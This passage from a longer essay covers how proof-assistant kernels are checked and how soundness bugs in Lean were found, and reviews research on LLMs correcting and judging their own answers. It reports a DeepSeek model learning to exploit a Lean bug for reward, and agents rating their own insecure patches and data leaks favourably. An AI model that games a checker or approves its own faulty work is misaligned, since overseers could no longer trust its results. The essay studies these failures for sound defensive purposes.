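Under the theorem, a stronger theory can still prove a weaker one consistent. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But ZFC assumes more than arithmetic does, so the proof will hardly persuade someone who seriously doubts arithmetic.

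The theorem also does not concern computer code. A proof assistant can prove that a particular program follows a set of rules without proving that the rules are consistent. It can also check any single proof, since doing so takes a finite number of steps. If its kernel accepts a proof of `False`, that proof is enough to show that the proof assistant has a fault.

### Provers verified with outside help

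John Harrison took up the problem in 2006 for HOL Light, a proof assistant he had written with a kernel of about 400 lines. He used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of that kernel. To get round Gödel's theorem, he dropped the axiom that an infinite collection exists, and HOL Light could then prove the weaker system consistent. To prove the full system consistent, he had to strengthen HOL Light with a new axiom. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) explains that Gödel's theorem leaves little alternative to adding an axiom. *HOL in HOL* (2026) also treats the cases with and without infinity separately.

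Harrison's model left out parts of the real program. *Developments in Formal Proofs* mentions two features of OCaml, HOL Light's programming language, that could defeat the kernel. One bypassed OCaml's type system, and the other let a program edit the text of a theorem after the kernel had accepted it. Later researchers closed these gaps with CakeML, a similar language with an exact mathematical definition and a verified compiler. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell used it to build Candle, a version of HOL Light. They used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove Candle sound down to its machine code.

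Jared Davis's Milawa (2009) starts from a small checker that accepts only very detailed proofs. Davis used it to prove that a more capable checker, which allows larger steps, accepts only theorems that the small one could also establish. He then switched to the more capable checker and repeated the process several times. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this, because each proof shows only that the new checker is as sound as the old one. If the original were unsound, the rest could be too, so Myreen and Davis later used HOL4 to prove that both the original checker and the machine code that ran it were sound.

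Rocq's theory is more complicated. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) describes an effort, now called MetaRocq, to verify a realistic checker for it using Rocq itself. *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) points out that MetaRocq's proof assumes normalisation, which roughly means that every computation in the theory eventually ends. The project has to assume this because normalisation implies consistency, so by Gödel's theorem Rocq cannot prove it for its own full theory. People still use Rocq's original kernel in everyday work, and this proof does not rule out bugs there.

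Lean's equivalent is Lean4Lean, a checker for Lean that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean. It can check the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20–50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro had earlier proved on paper that Lean's theory is consistent if ZFC remains consistent with any finite number of "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports an error in a related part of that work. The consistency result can still be proved another way, but the error affects facts that he needs to prove the checker correct. The 2026 version of *Lean4Lean* still describes the verification as work in progress.

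All of these projects still require trusting an extra axiom, an unproved assumption or another proof assistant. The other proof assistant doesn't have to be flawless, because a bug in HOL4, for example, would undermine Candle's proof only if that proof depended on the bug. Similarly, a poor second compiler can still expose one that has been tampered with.

### Proofs of False from March to September

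In March 2026, Tristan Stérin reported seven proofs of `False` in Rocq. He found them with Claude Opus 4.6, an LLM from Anthropic, and some tips from experts. He found none in Lean's official kernel.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, then argued for several independent kernels. In a June presentation, Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, lists the official C++ kernel alongside Lean4Lean and two Rust kernels, nanoda and nanobruijn. It argues that disagreements between independent kernels reveal bugs that neither would catch alone.

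The first fix of the summer, on 22 July, was for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required a malicious *metaprogram*, a program inside a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file. Such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways. Exploiting the bug could not get a bad proof past comparator, the tool Lean FRO recommends for untrusted proofs. Comparator runs the file in isolation, exports the finished proof as plain data and has a kernel check it in a separate process.

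The next one could, and it came to light through a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Kumar, one of Candle's developers, published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes it as a cheeky part of the launch of his company, which uses Candle.

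On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of `False`. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report, and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced it the same day. De Moura said, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists five confirmed soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. On 21 August, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) closed three more ways to prove `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported them, using the company's internal models. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, adds that all three need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people checking proofs from untrusted sources rather than their own work.

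Some of the faults were in software that the kernel depends on. One of the August routes used a counter in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for every Lean program. The August release also required a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept false results.

A compiler can cause the same trouble if a proof relies on it. Lean has an option that lets a proof use the result of compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel calculate it. While trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, the security company Trail of Bits found that one text operation gave different results in compiled code and in its logical definition. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean lists the additional assumption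 when a user asks what the proof depends on, but the check marks in the editor would have misled anyone who looked only at them.

Lean isn't unusually flawed for a proof assistant. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic) that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many others. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. Lean 4's kernel gained features to make it faster, and those features introduced bugs. The number of bugs found in 2026 also reflects how hard people and LLMs were looking, so it can't show whether Lean is less sound than a prover that has been examined less.

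### Two bugs in one proof

The Collatz case seems to count against independent checkers, since nanoda also approved the false proof. In a postmortem on 1 August, De Moura explained what had happened. A user of the discussion site Tildes, skybrian, quotes it at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The fault in Lean's kernel concerned *inductive types*, which define a kind of object by listing the ways to build it. For example, a tree might be defined as a node with a list of smaller trees attached. The kernel converted complicated definitions like this into a simpler form before checking them, but the conversion sometimes dropped part of a definition, so the kernel never checked that part.

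Nanoda did check what Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug that made it fail to verify the name of a type in another kind of expression. In the place Lean's kernel did not check, the Collatz proof contained an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date version would have rejected the proof.

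The two mistakes had different causes, so this was a false pass without a shared error. The earlier arithmetic doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the target's errors are accidental. If each of two kernels wrongly accepts one in 1,000 accidental errors, for unrelated reasons, both will accept only about one in a million. An LLM searching for a proof that fools both doesn't have to rely on such a coincidence. If it takes a week to find a bug in each kernel, and one proof can exploit both bugs, the search takes about two weeks, only twice as long as for one kernel.

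Combining the bugs will not always be possible. It was easier than usual here because the author could put almost anything in the part that Lean's kernel skipped. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as users keep both kernels up to date. That seems right, though a published bug report for one kernel can help someone attack users who haven't yet updated. Kumar believes the timing of the nanoda report was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the model had seen it.

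The other faults varied in how far they reached.

| Fault in Lean, with the date of the fix | Nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a definition (28 July) | Did not have it, but an old version accepted the Collatz proof through a different bug | Had the same fault |
| Answers that depended on earlier queries (21 August) | Rejected both known exploits | Unknown |
| Badly formed term let through (21 August) | Accepted the same false proof | Probably did not have it |
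| Overflowing counter in the runtime (21 August) | Unaffected | Uses the same runtime |

Lean4Lean had the July fault because Carneiro had adapted the official kernel's code for inductive types. The Lean4Lean project had not yet verified that area. The code therefore lacked independent reimplementation and formal proof, two of the three protections that Carneiro had recommended in 2024. The third was testing.

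The badly formed term is more worrying for the idea of independent kernels. A different person had written nanoda in another language, yet the same false proof passed both kernels. Knight and Leveson had found similar overlapping errors in separately written programs. Running Lean4Lean as a third kernel would probably have helped, because it seems not to have had the bug.

Lean FRO's plans for September 2026 to February 2027 include a simple command to recheck a project with an alternative kernel, and another to recheck it with every kernel that comes with Lean. Lean FRO wants such checks to become routine for all users.

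### How long a false proof could last

Two formal methods specialists, who sign as Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on whether an AI-generated Lean proof will fool experts. The bet, described in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, runs for a year from the article's publication in September 2026. Max wins if a false proof passes comparator and then survives at least 48 hours of discussion in which two or more experienced Lean programmers examine it.

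Max's argument depends on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results such as a proof that the checker accepts. If cheating earns the reward, training can teach the model to cheat. This had already happened in a milder form. Rute (2025) reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had learned to write proofs that triggered a bug in Lean's front end, the part that processes a file before the kernel sees it. Lean then failed to report that the proof was incomplete and never sent it to the kernel.

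Thomas expects more soundness bugs but thinks experts will spot the proofs that exploit them. An exploit usually has to do something odd, and Lean lets people examine a proof in many ways. If someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Thomas worries more about a small exploit in millions of lines of generated code. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits, and nobody is likely to read them all.

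### Comparing the rules with themselves

The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that Joachim Breitner announced in January 2026, runs many kernels on the same valid and invalid proofs. The site's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* is a small example of the problem of self-checking.

In Lean, a natural number is either 0 or one more than another natural number. A kernel works out rules for calculating from this definition. For addition, the rules are a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. An exported proof file also includes a copy of the underlying rules. A correct kernel derives its own version from the definition and compares it with the copy.

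The test file contains a wrong rule that always gives the result for 0, so a + (b + 1) equals a. With a = 2 and b = 0, this gives 2 + 1 = 2. Kernels have built-in arithmetic for particular numbers, which still gives 2 + 1 = 3. It follows that 3 = 2, which proves `False`.

A faulty kernel may compare the rules in the file with themselves. They will always match, so the kernel will accept any rule. Nanoda once accepted this proof, but its developer has since fixed the fault, and the current version rejects it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a newer kernel, written from scratch in Rust, that also derives rules of this kind itself instead of taking them from the file.

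The important difference is the source of the second copy of the rules. The kernel can use the same arithmetic, run on the same computer and still catch the wrong rule if it starts from the definition, because the definition is an independent reference. A program that rejects every proof, like the one in the arena, also passes this test. The site therefore also runs valid proofs, which that program wrongly rejects.

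The arena needs a standard for the right verdict, which is easy to set when a proof leads to `False` but harder for unusual cases that do no obvious harm. Breitner (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*, asked whether the specification for an external checker was the official kernel, including all its odd behaviour. In January, nanoda was more lenient than the official kernel about what counted as a theorem. Nobody could use this to prove `False`, but Breitner preferred the kernels to agree, and nanoda's developer soon added the stricter rule.

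That change was harmless, but the same practice could copy a fault from the official kernel into other kernels. If nanoda correctly rejected a proof that the official kernel wrongly accepted, a developer who took the official kernel as the standard might change nanoda to accept it too. A written mathematical definition of Lean's theory would let people decide which kernel was wrong. Carneiro is working on one as part of Lean4Lean.

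### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example in which "+" is redefined as multiplication. Lean accepts a proof of "1 + 0 = 0" because 1 × 0 is 0. The kernel is correct, but Lean's usual display shows a statement that any reader would take to be false.

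Comparator guards against this trick by comparing the exported statement with a trusted file written by someone else. That person may also leave out a condition or define a term slightly wrongly, and the kernel will then approve a correct proof of something other than the intended theorem. Thomas admits that his side of the wager gives little attention to this danger.

The gap is often wider for software, because its users want many things that nobody has written down. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. According to one of the main theorems, compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This would also be true if the compressor and decompressor both did nothing, but lean-zip has other theorems about the compression format that rule out that particular case.

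*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent tested lean-zip, a program partly verified in Lean, on 105 million automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is a strong result for the proofs, but it found two bugs that they didn't cover. One was in the part that reads archives, about which nobody had proved anything. A tiny file with an enormous stated size could crash it. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

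Meaning can also change in the work by Klaus and colleagues when their tools translate a program from Rust into Lean, before the AI systems prove anything about it. If the translation changed what the program does, the kernel would correctly approve a proof about the Lean version, but that proof might not hold for the Rust program people actually run.

Max and Thomas suggest treating new definitions in a formal proof as suspiciously as mathematicians treat new axioms. Lean FRO is building Palomar, a registry that publishes the exact statement of each verified result, the libraries it depends on and reviewers' comments. Readers can then inspect a statement without reading millions of lines of proof. Someone still has to judge whether its meaning matches its title, and that judge should preferably not be another copy of the LLM that wrote the definitions.

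## A language model judging its own answers

Most questions people ask LLMs have no formal statement for a kernel to check. The easiest alternative is having the model review its own answer. Researchers who tried this hoped that recognising a mistake would be easier than avoiding it, as it often is for someone rereading a letter before posting it.

### Review with and without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models of the time could correct their own answers. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and was given the review when it answered again. They called this *intrinsic* self-correction because all the feedback came from the model itself.

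Earlier papers had reported large gains from the same procedure. But in those experiments a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the review as soon as the model was right, so the model could retry wrong answers but had no chance to change a right one. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this check.

| Model and test | First answer | Up to two reviews, stopping once the answer is right | Two reviews without that help |
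|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The third column is less impressive than it looks, because each common-sense question has five options. A model that dropped every answer marked wrong and guessed at random among the rest would go from 75.8% to about 88% accuracy in two rounds.

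Every score in the last column is lower than the score for the first answer. GPT-4 was tested on 200 questions per test, so its drop in mathematics amounts to 13 questions. GPT-3.5 took the full tests, each with more than 1,200 questions, and its drop on common sense is far too large to be chance. The wrong options on that test are plausible, and asking the model to reconsider seems to have pushed it towards one of them. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, but when it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

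Reviewing its own answers can lower a model's accuracy most when the model is already accurate. At 95.5% accuracy, right answers outnumber wrong ones by about 21 to 1. If the review makes 1% of the right answers wrong, it has to correct more than 21% of the wrong ones to break even.

Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 answer school mathematics questions and criticise each other's answers. After nine responses in all, the copies were right 83.0% of the time, against 76.7% for a single answer. Asking the model nine times and taking the most common answer was simpler and did better, at 88.2%. Both methods can remove mistakes the model makes only on some runs, and the debate seems to have added nothing beyond that.

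### Help hidden in the prompt

Some of the earlier gains from self-review came from a poor first attempt. In one writing task, the first prompt left out instructions that the later feedback included. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with the original prompts, self-review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-review lowered the score to 75.1.

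Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field for problems of this kind. They argue that a test of self-correction is fair only if the model had every reasonable advantage when it gave its first answer. A test is unfair if the system searches the web only during the review, because the model could have searched before answering. Letting the system run the model's code during the review is fair, because the code doesn't exist until the model has written it.

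By this standard, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets LLMs correct themselves on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to review, such as those whose answers split into parts. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can then check each one's birthplace separately. Self-correction also worked when the model received reliable outside feedback, or when developers had trained it to self-correct on a large amount of data. The bottleneck was producing correct feedback.

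### Errors that reasoning models do catch

Developers have since trained "reasoning" models, which write out long working, and often go back over it, before they answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can catch errors in the middle of that working.

A model began solving a mathematics problem and stopped after 100 tokens, or a few sentences. A second model inserted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point or a division in place of a multiplication. The first model then continued from the altered text as though it had written all of it. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the second model changed this to 1.5 times in the solution. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, wrote one more sentence, then stated that the problem gave 1.2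 and corrected the rate.

| Model | School mathematics, undisturbed | With an error inserted into its own working |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |

R1 recovered from nearly all the errors without outside feedback. This is real self-correction, and it shows that the 2023 result was not a permanent limit. When each model continued work that a different model had begun, R1 still scored 87.0%, but QwQ's score fell to 24.0%, perhaps because the unfamiliar style did not trigger its habit of checking.

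But the inserted errors were not the model's own. Silver and colleagues say this may have made them artificially easy to catch, and suggest inserting mistakes the model was likely to make. As with the mutants in circuit testing, the experiment mostly measures *m*, the ordinary misses, and provides little information about *c*, the overlap in errors. The overtime problem, including the figure 1.2, also stayed in view during the check. If the model had misread the problem the first time, it could easily have misread it again.

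Later work has narrowed the question. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that self-correction may work differently from task to task, so researchers should stop asking whether it works in general. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) includes reasoning models and asks them for an explicit revision after they have deliberated. This tests whether another review is worth having, but not whether the deliberation helped.

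*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that when small models correct their own answers, accuracy falls as the correction text grows past some point. This happens in both reasoning models and ordinary ones. Length may be partly a symptom of difficulty, since a model is likely to write more when a question is hard for it.

### Why a high score for one's own work proves little

Companies also use LLM judges to score or rank answers, often including the judge's own. Three separate effects can distort the scores. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, even when nobody has told it which are its own. A *label effect* is a change in the score caused by telling the judge who wrote an answer, truthfully or not. *Self-attribution bias* can distort the score when the conversation presents an action as something the model has just done.

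Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that gives its own answers high scores may be biased or may have written good answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate bias from quality by comparing the judge's scores with a reference they call the gold judgment.

Suppose that the judge's own answer is better than a rival's by an amount δ, and that the judge adds a bonus b for its own work. Chen and colleagues model the chance that it chooses its own answer as σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would choose that answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average difference between the two:

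DBG = average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

If the answers are equally good, δ is 0 and the unbiased judge chooses each half the time. With a bonus of 0.5 for its own answer, the judge chooses that answer 62% of the time, so the DBG score is 12 percentage points.

In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own answers. It picked them over Llama's 52.3% of the time, but they were better 54.5% of the time according to the gold judgment. Qwen would seem to have a small bias toward its own answers if its judgment were compared only with Llama's, which picked Qwen's answers exactly 50% of the time.

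Small models showed much more bias. The DBG score was 41.7 points for a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Training a model to reason didn't remove the bias. Chen and colleagues compared three models built on the same Qwen2.5-32B base, each judging its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

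| Judge | Own answers preferred by the judge | Preferred by the gold judgment | DBG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.8% | 60.2% | 2.6 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 53.8% | 49.0% | 4.8 points |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 93.0% | 92.4% | 0.6 points |

QwQ's score needs careful interpretation because a lopsided comparison can hide a bias. QwQ's answers were so much better than Llama's that even if it had always chosen its own, it could have scored only 7.6 points. By the formula, a bonus of 0.5 moves an even contest by 12 points but moves a contest with δ = 3 by less than 2.

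The gold judgment was a vote of three other LLMs. Chen and colleagues compared it with human judgments on 100 pairs of answers, and the two agreed on 74. If the three LLMs and the judge all rated answers higher for the same empty flourish, the subtraction would remove that shared bias along with the real quality.

### Judges that favour their rivals

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of nearly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 tasks, and two LLMs with no other role in the study scored the answers out of 10. A pair counted as equal if the scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs containing its own answer, once in each order, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times. From this they subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when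 neither was its own. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of general habits, such as preferring long answers.

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of about 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of about 23 points towards other models' answers. Eight models were biased towards their own answers, nine were biased towards other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

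Yang and colleagues also checked whether each judge could recognise a clearly better answer. Thirteen of the 20 did so at least 80% of the time, but six of these still favoured themselves noticeably, so skill at judging doesn't guarantee fairness. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, did little better than chance on this easy test, possibly because the prompt required a single-letter verdict.

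A very different design also undermines the idea that judges generally favor their own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models each make 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The elements were already written, so neither people nor other models had any text by the selecting model to score. All ten models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made it.

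Seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. These changes reduced the average self-preference to 0.003 points. Removing the text may have made it too hard for the models to recognise their own work, so the result doesn't rule out that they prefer their own prose.

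Image captions gave a less reassuring result. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, 2026) had 12 models that process both images and text caption 4,500 pictures and score the captions. All 12 favoured their own, even after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's captions were. Part of the difference may be because most of the 12 were small models, which Chen and colleagues had found to be the most biased.

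According to Chae and colleagues, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) traced almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing hard questions. That would make the problem more that a model repeats its errors when judging than that it favors its own answers. A model that judges a false answer correct would approve it whatever its source, so it could show no self-preference and still approve all its own mistakes.

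### "Your own selection"

Chae and colleagues then tested the effect of labels. They took pairs of selections, one made by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally. They showed the judge each selection on its own, labeled either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Half of the labels were false.

The "own" label raised the score by an average of 0.43 points on the 7-point scale, and the effect was in the same direction for all ten judges. The actual source of the selection had no detectable effect. Six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second.

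The effect was weaker when the judges assessed full research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale and made the proposals seem more novel, but slightly lowered their feasibility scores.

### The same patch in two places

Coding agents, which are LLMs that edit software and run commands, often review their own changes before submitting them. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this kind of review on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared:

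- In a fresh context, a user's message in a new conversation contained the action and asked for a rating.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appeared as the model's own last message, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

One experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. The models wrote patches (changes to the code) and rated how likely each was to be correct. The projects' own tests then showed which patches worked.

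Khullar and colleagues summarised the ratings with the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Suppose two passing patches have ratings of 7 and 8, and two failing ones have 3 and 5. The passing patch has the higher rating in all four pairings of a passing patch with a failing one, so the AUROC is 1. If the judge adds 2 to every rating, the AUROC is still 1, because the order hasn't changed. But if it adds 3 to the failing patches alone, their ratings rise to 6 and 8. The passing patch is then rated higher in two pairings, lower in one and equal in one, and the AUROC drops to 0.625.

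The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. If a patch that passed is randomly paired with one that failed, the failed patch gets the higher rating in about one of 100 pairings in a fresh context and about 11 of 100 in the same-turn format. The AUROC would have stayed at 0.99 if the models had raised all their ratings equally, so they must have raised them mainly for patches that failed. Khullar and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted the ratings.

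These figures come from one setting, built from bug reports that a weaker model had failed to fix, and they don't show how well LLMs judge code in general. But the bias also appeared in judgments of safety. In one experiment, comments planted in the code tricked the model into writing insecure patches. In one format, self-attribution made the model five times as likely to approve such a patch. In another experiment, a model could leak confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

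Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating insecure code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. They tested only one model this way.

The bias was usually strongest when the model had actually written the action. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's patches in the same two formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. This can mislead developers, who often test a reviewing model on stored examples from other sources. The model would look reliable in the test and then do worse when reviewing its own work.

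Khullar and colleagues also told models directly who had written a patch, while keeping the patch in the user's message. Average ratings typically stayed within 0.5 points of each other on a 10-point scale, and the researchers concluded that explicit labels matter little. Chae and colleagues found a shift of similar size, though the two conclusions seem to conflict. Their shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Chae and colleagues isolated the labels in 4,800 matched judgments, so they could detect a small, steady effect. Khullar and colleagues compared labels with the patch's position in the conversation, which changed ratings much more. The tasks also differ, and a judge's view of whether a story is original is probably easier to sway than its view of whether code is secure.

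In a review step, the answer's position in the conversation matters more than how it is labeled. Writing "another model produced this" under the agent's last message would be a poor substitute for starting a new conversation, because the message would still appear as the agent's own.

### Whether another model is independent

A judge with a fresh context still has the same training. Using a different model seems the obvious next step, though Knight and Leveson's experiment, discussed earlier in connection with compilers, is a reason for caution.

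In 1986, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for part of a simulated missile defence system. Each program was right on more than 99% of the million inputs, and six made no errors. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as if their failures had been unrelated. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

LLMs have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 LLMs. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design gave the same wrong answer more often.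 Larger and more accurate models also made strongly correlated errors, even when from different companies.

The 60% applies only to cases in which both models were wrong, so it is not itself *c*. Suppose a judge would miss half of the questions the target missed, and would give the same wrong answer as the target on 60% of those. It would then share 30% of the target's errors. Such a judge would be much better than one that shared all of them, but far from independent.

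Raw agreement exaggerates the problem in another way. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, also 2025) therefore uses a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. LLM judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them by this measure. The paper also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. If that continues, switching to another company's model will add less independence each year.

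The newer measurements concern favouritism more than shared mistakes. In the captioning study by Koyama and colleagues, models in some families favoured one another's captions. LLaVA-1.5, for example, favoured captions by other LLaVA models. Koyama and colleagues suspect that reused components and overlapping training data cause this. Such favouritism is a good reason to choose a judge from outside the target's family, though it doesn't show how many of the target's errors that judge would share.

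In the study by Khullar and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches equally reliably when they came from another model and when they were its own but shown in a fresh context, with an AUROC of 0.99 in both cases. In that setting, using a different model brought no measurable improvement over starting a new conversation. A different model would help only with errors that come from training, and an AUROC of 0.99 leaves few of those to find.

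### Which remedies have worked

Having the model judge its answer in a new conversation is the best-supported remedy for self-attribution bias. This takes somewhat more computation, because a follow-up question in the old conversation can reuse work the model has already done. Removing authorship labels is even easier and is sensible given what Chae and colleagues found, but they leave open whether this works reliably in other settings.

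Several methods reduce self-preference without replacing the judge. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style before judging. This lowered the DBG score from 18.7 points to 7.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority verdict. This cut the bias of four strongly biased models by 31.5% on average. Most of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not help consistently and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

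A panel of judges can balance out opposite biases. Koyama and colleagues found that a weighted combination of several models reduced favouritism without becoming worse at judging captions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *UDA* that, on one test, judges rated their own answers from 38% below to 90% above the ratings from other judges. They trained a small program to pull each judge's ratings towards the consensus, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. They warn that the consensus keeps any bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long answers. The vote among circuit designs had the same weakness, because a misreading shared by most of the designs won.

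Tools can catch errors that all the judges share. Kamoi and colleagues describe CRITIC, a system in which an LLM runs code or searches the web before revising an answer. They count it among the methods that use reliable outside feedback, but they list the same system without its tools among the failures. Running a program shows what it does, even if the model predicted something else, and a web page can contradict a fact the model has wrong. The model still has to choose what to run or search for and interpret the result, so tools do not remove every shared error.

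Running the code also let Khullar and colleagues measure self-attribution bias. When a model rated its own faulty patch highly, they knew the rating was wrong because the patch had failed tests written by the project's developers.

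## A model trained on its own verdicts

When a model wrongly passes a finished answer, as in the last section, one bad answer gets through and the model stays the same. Developers also train models on verdicts, and then a false pass affects later answers too.

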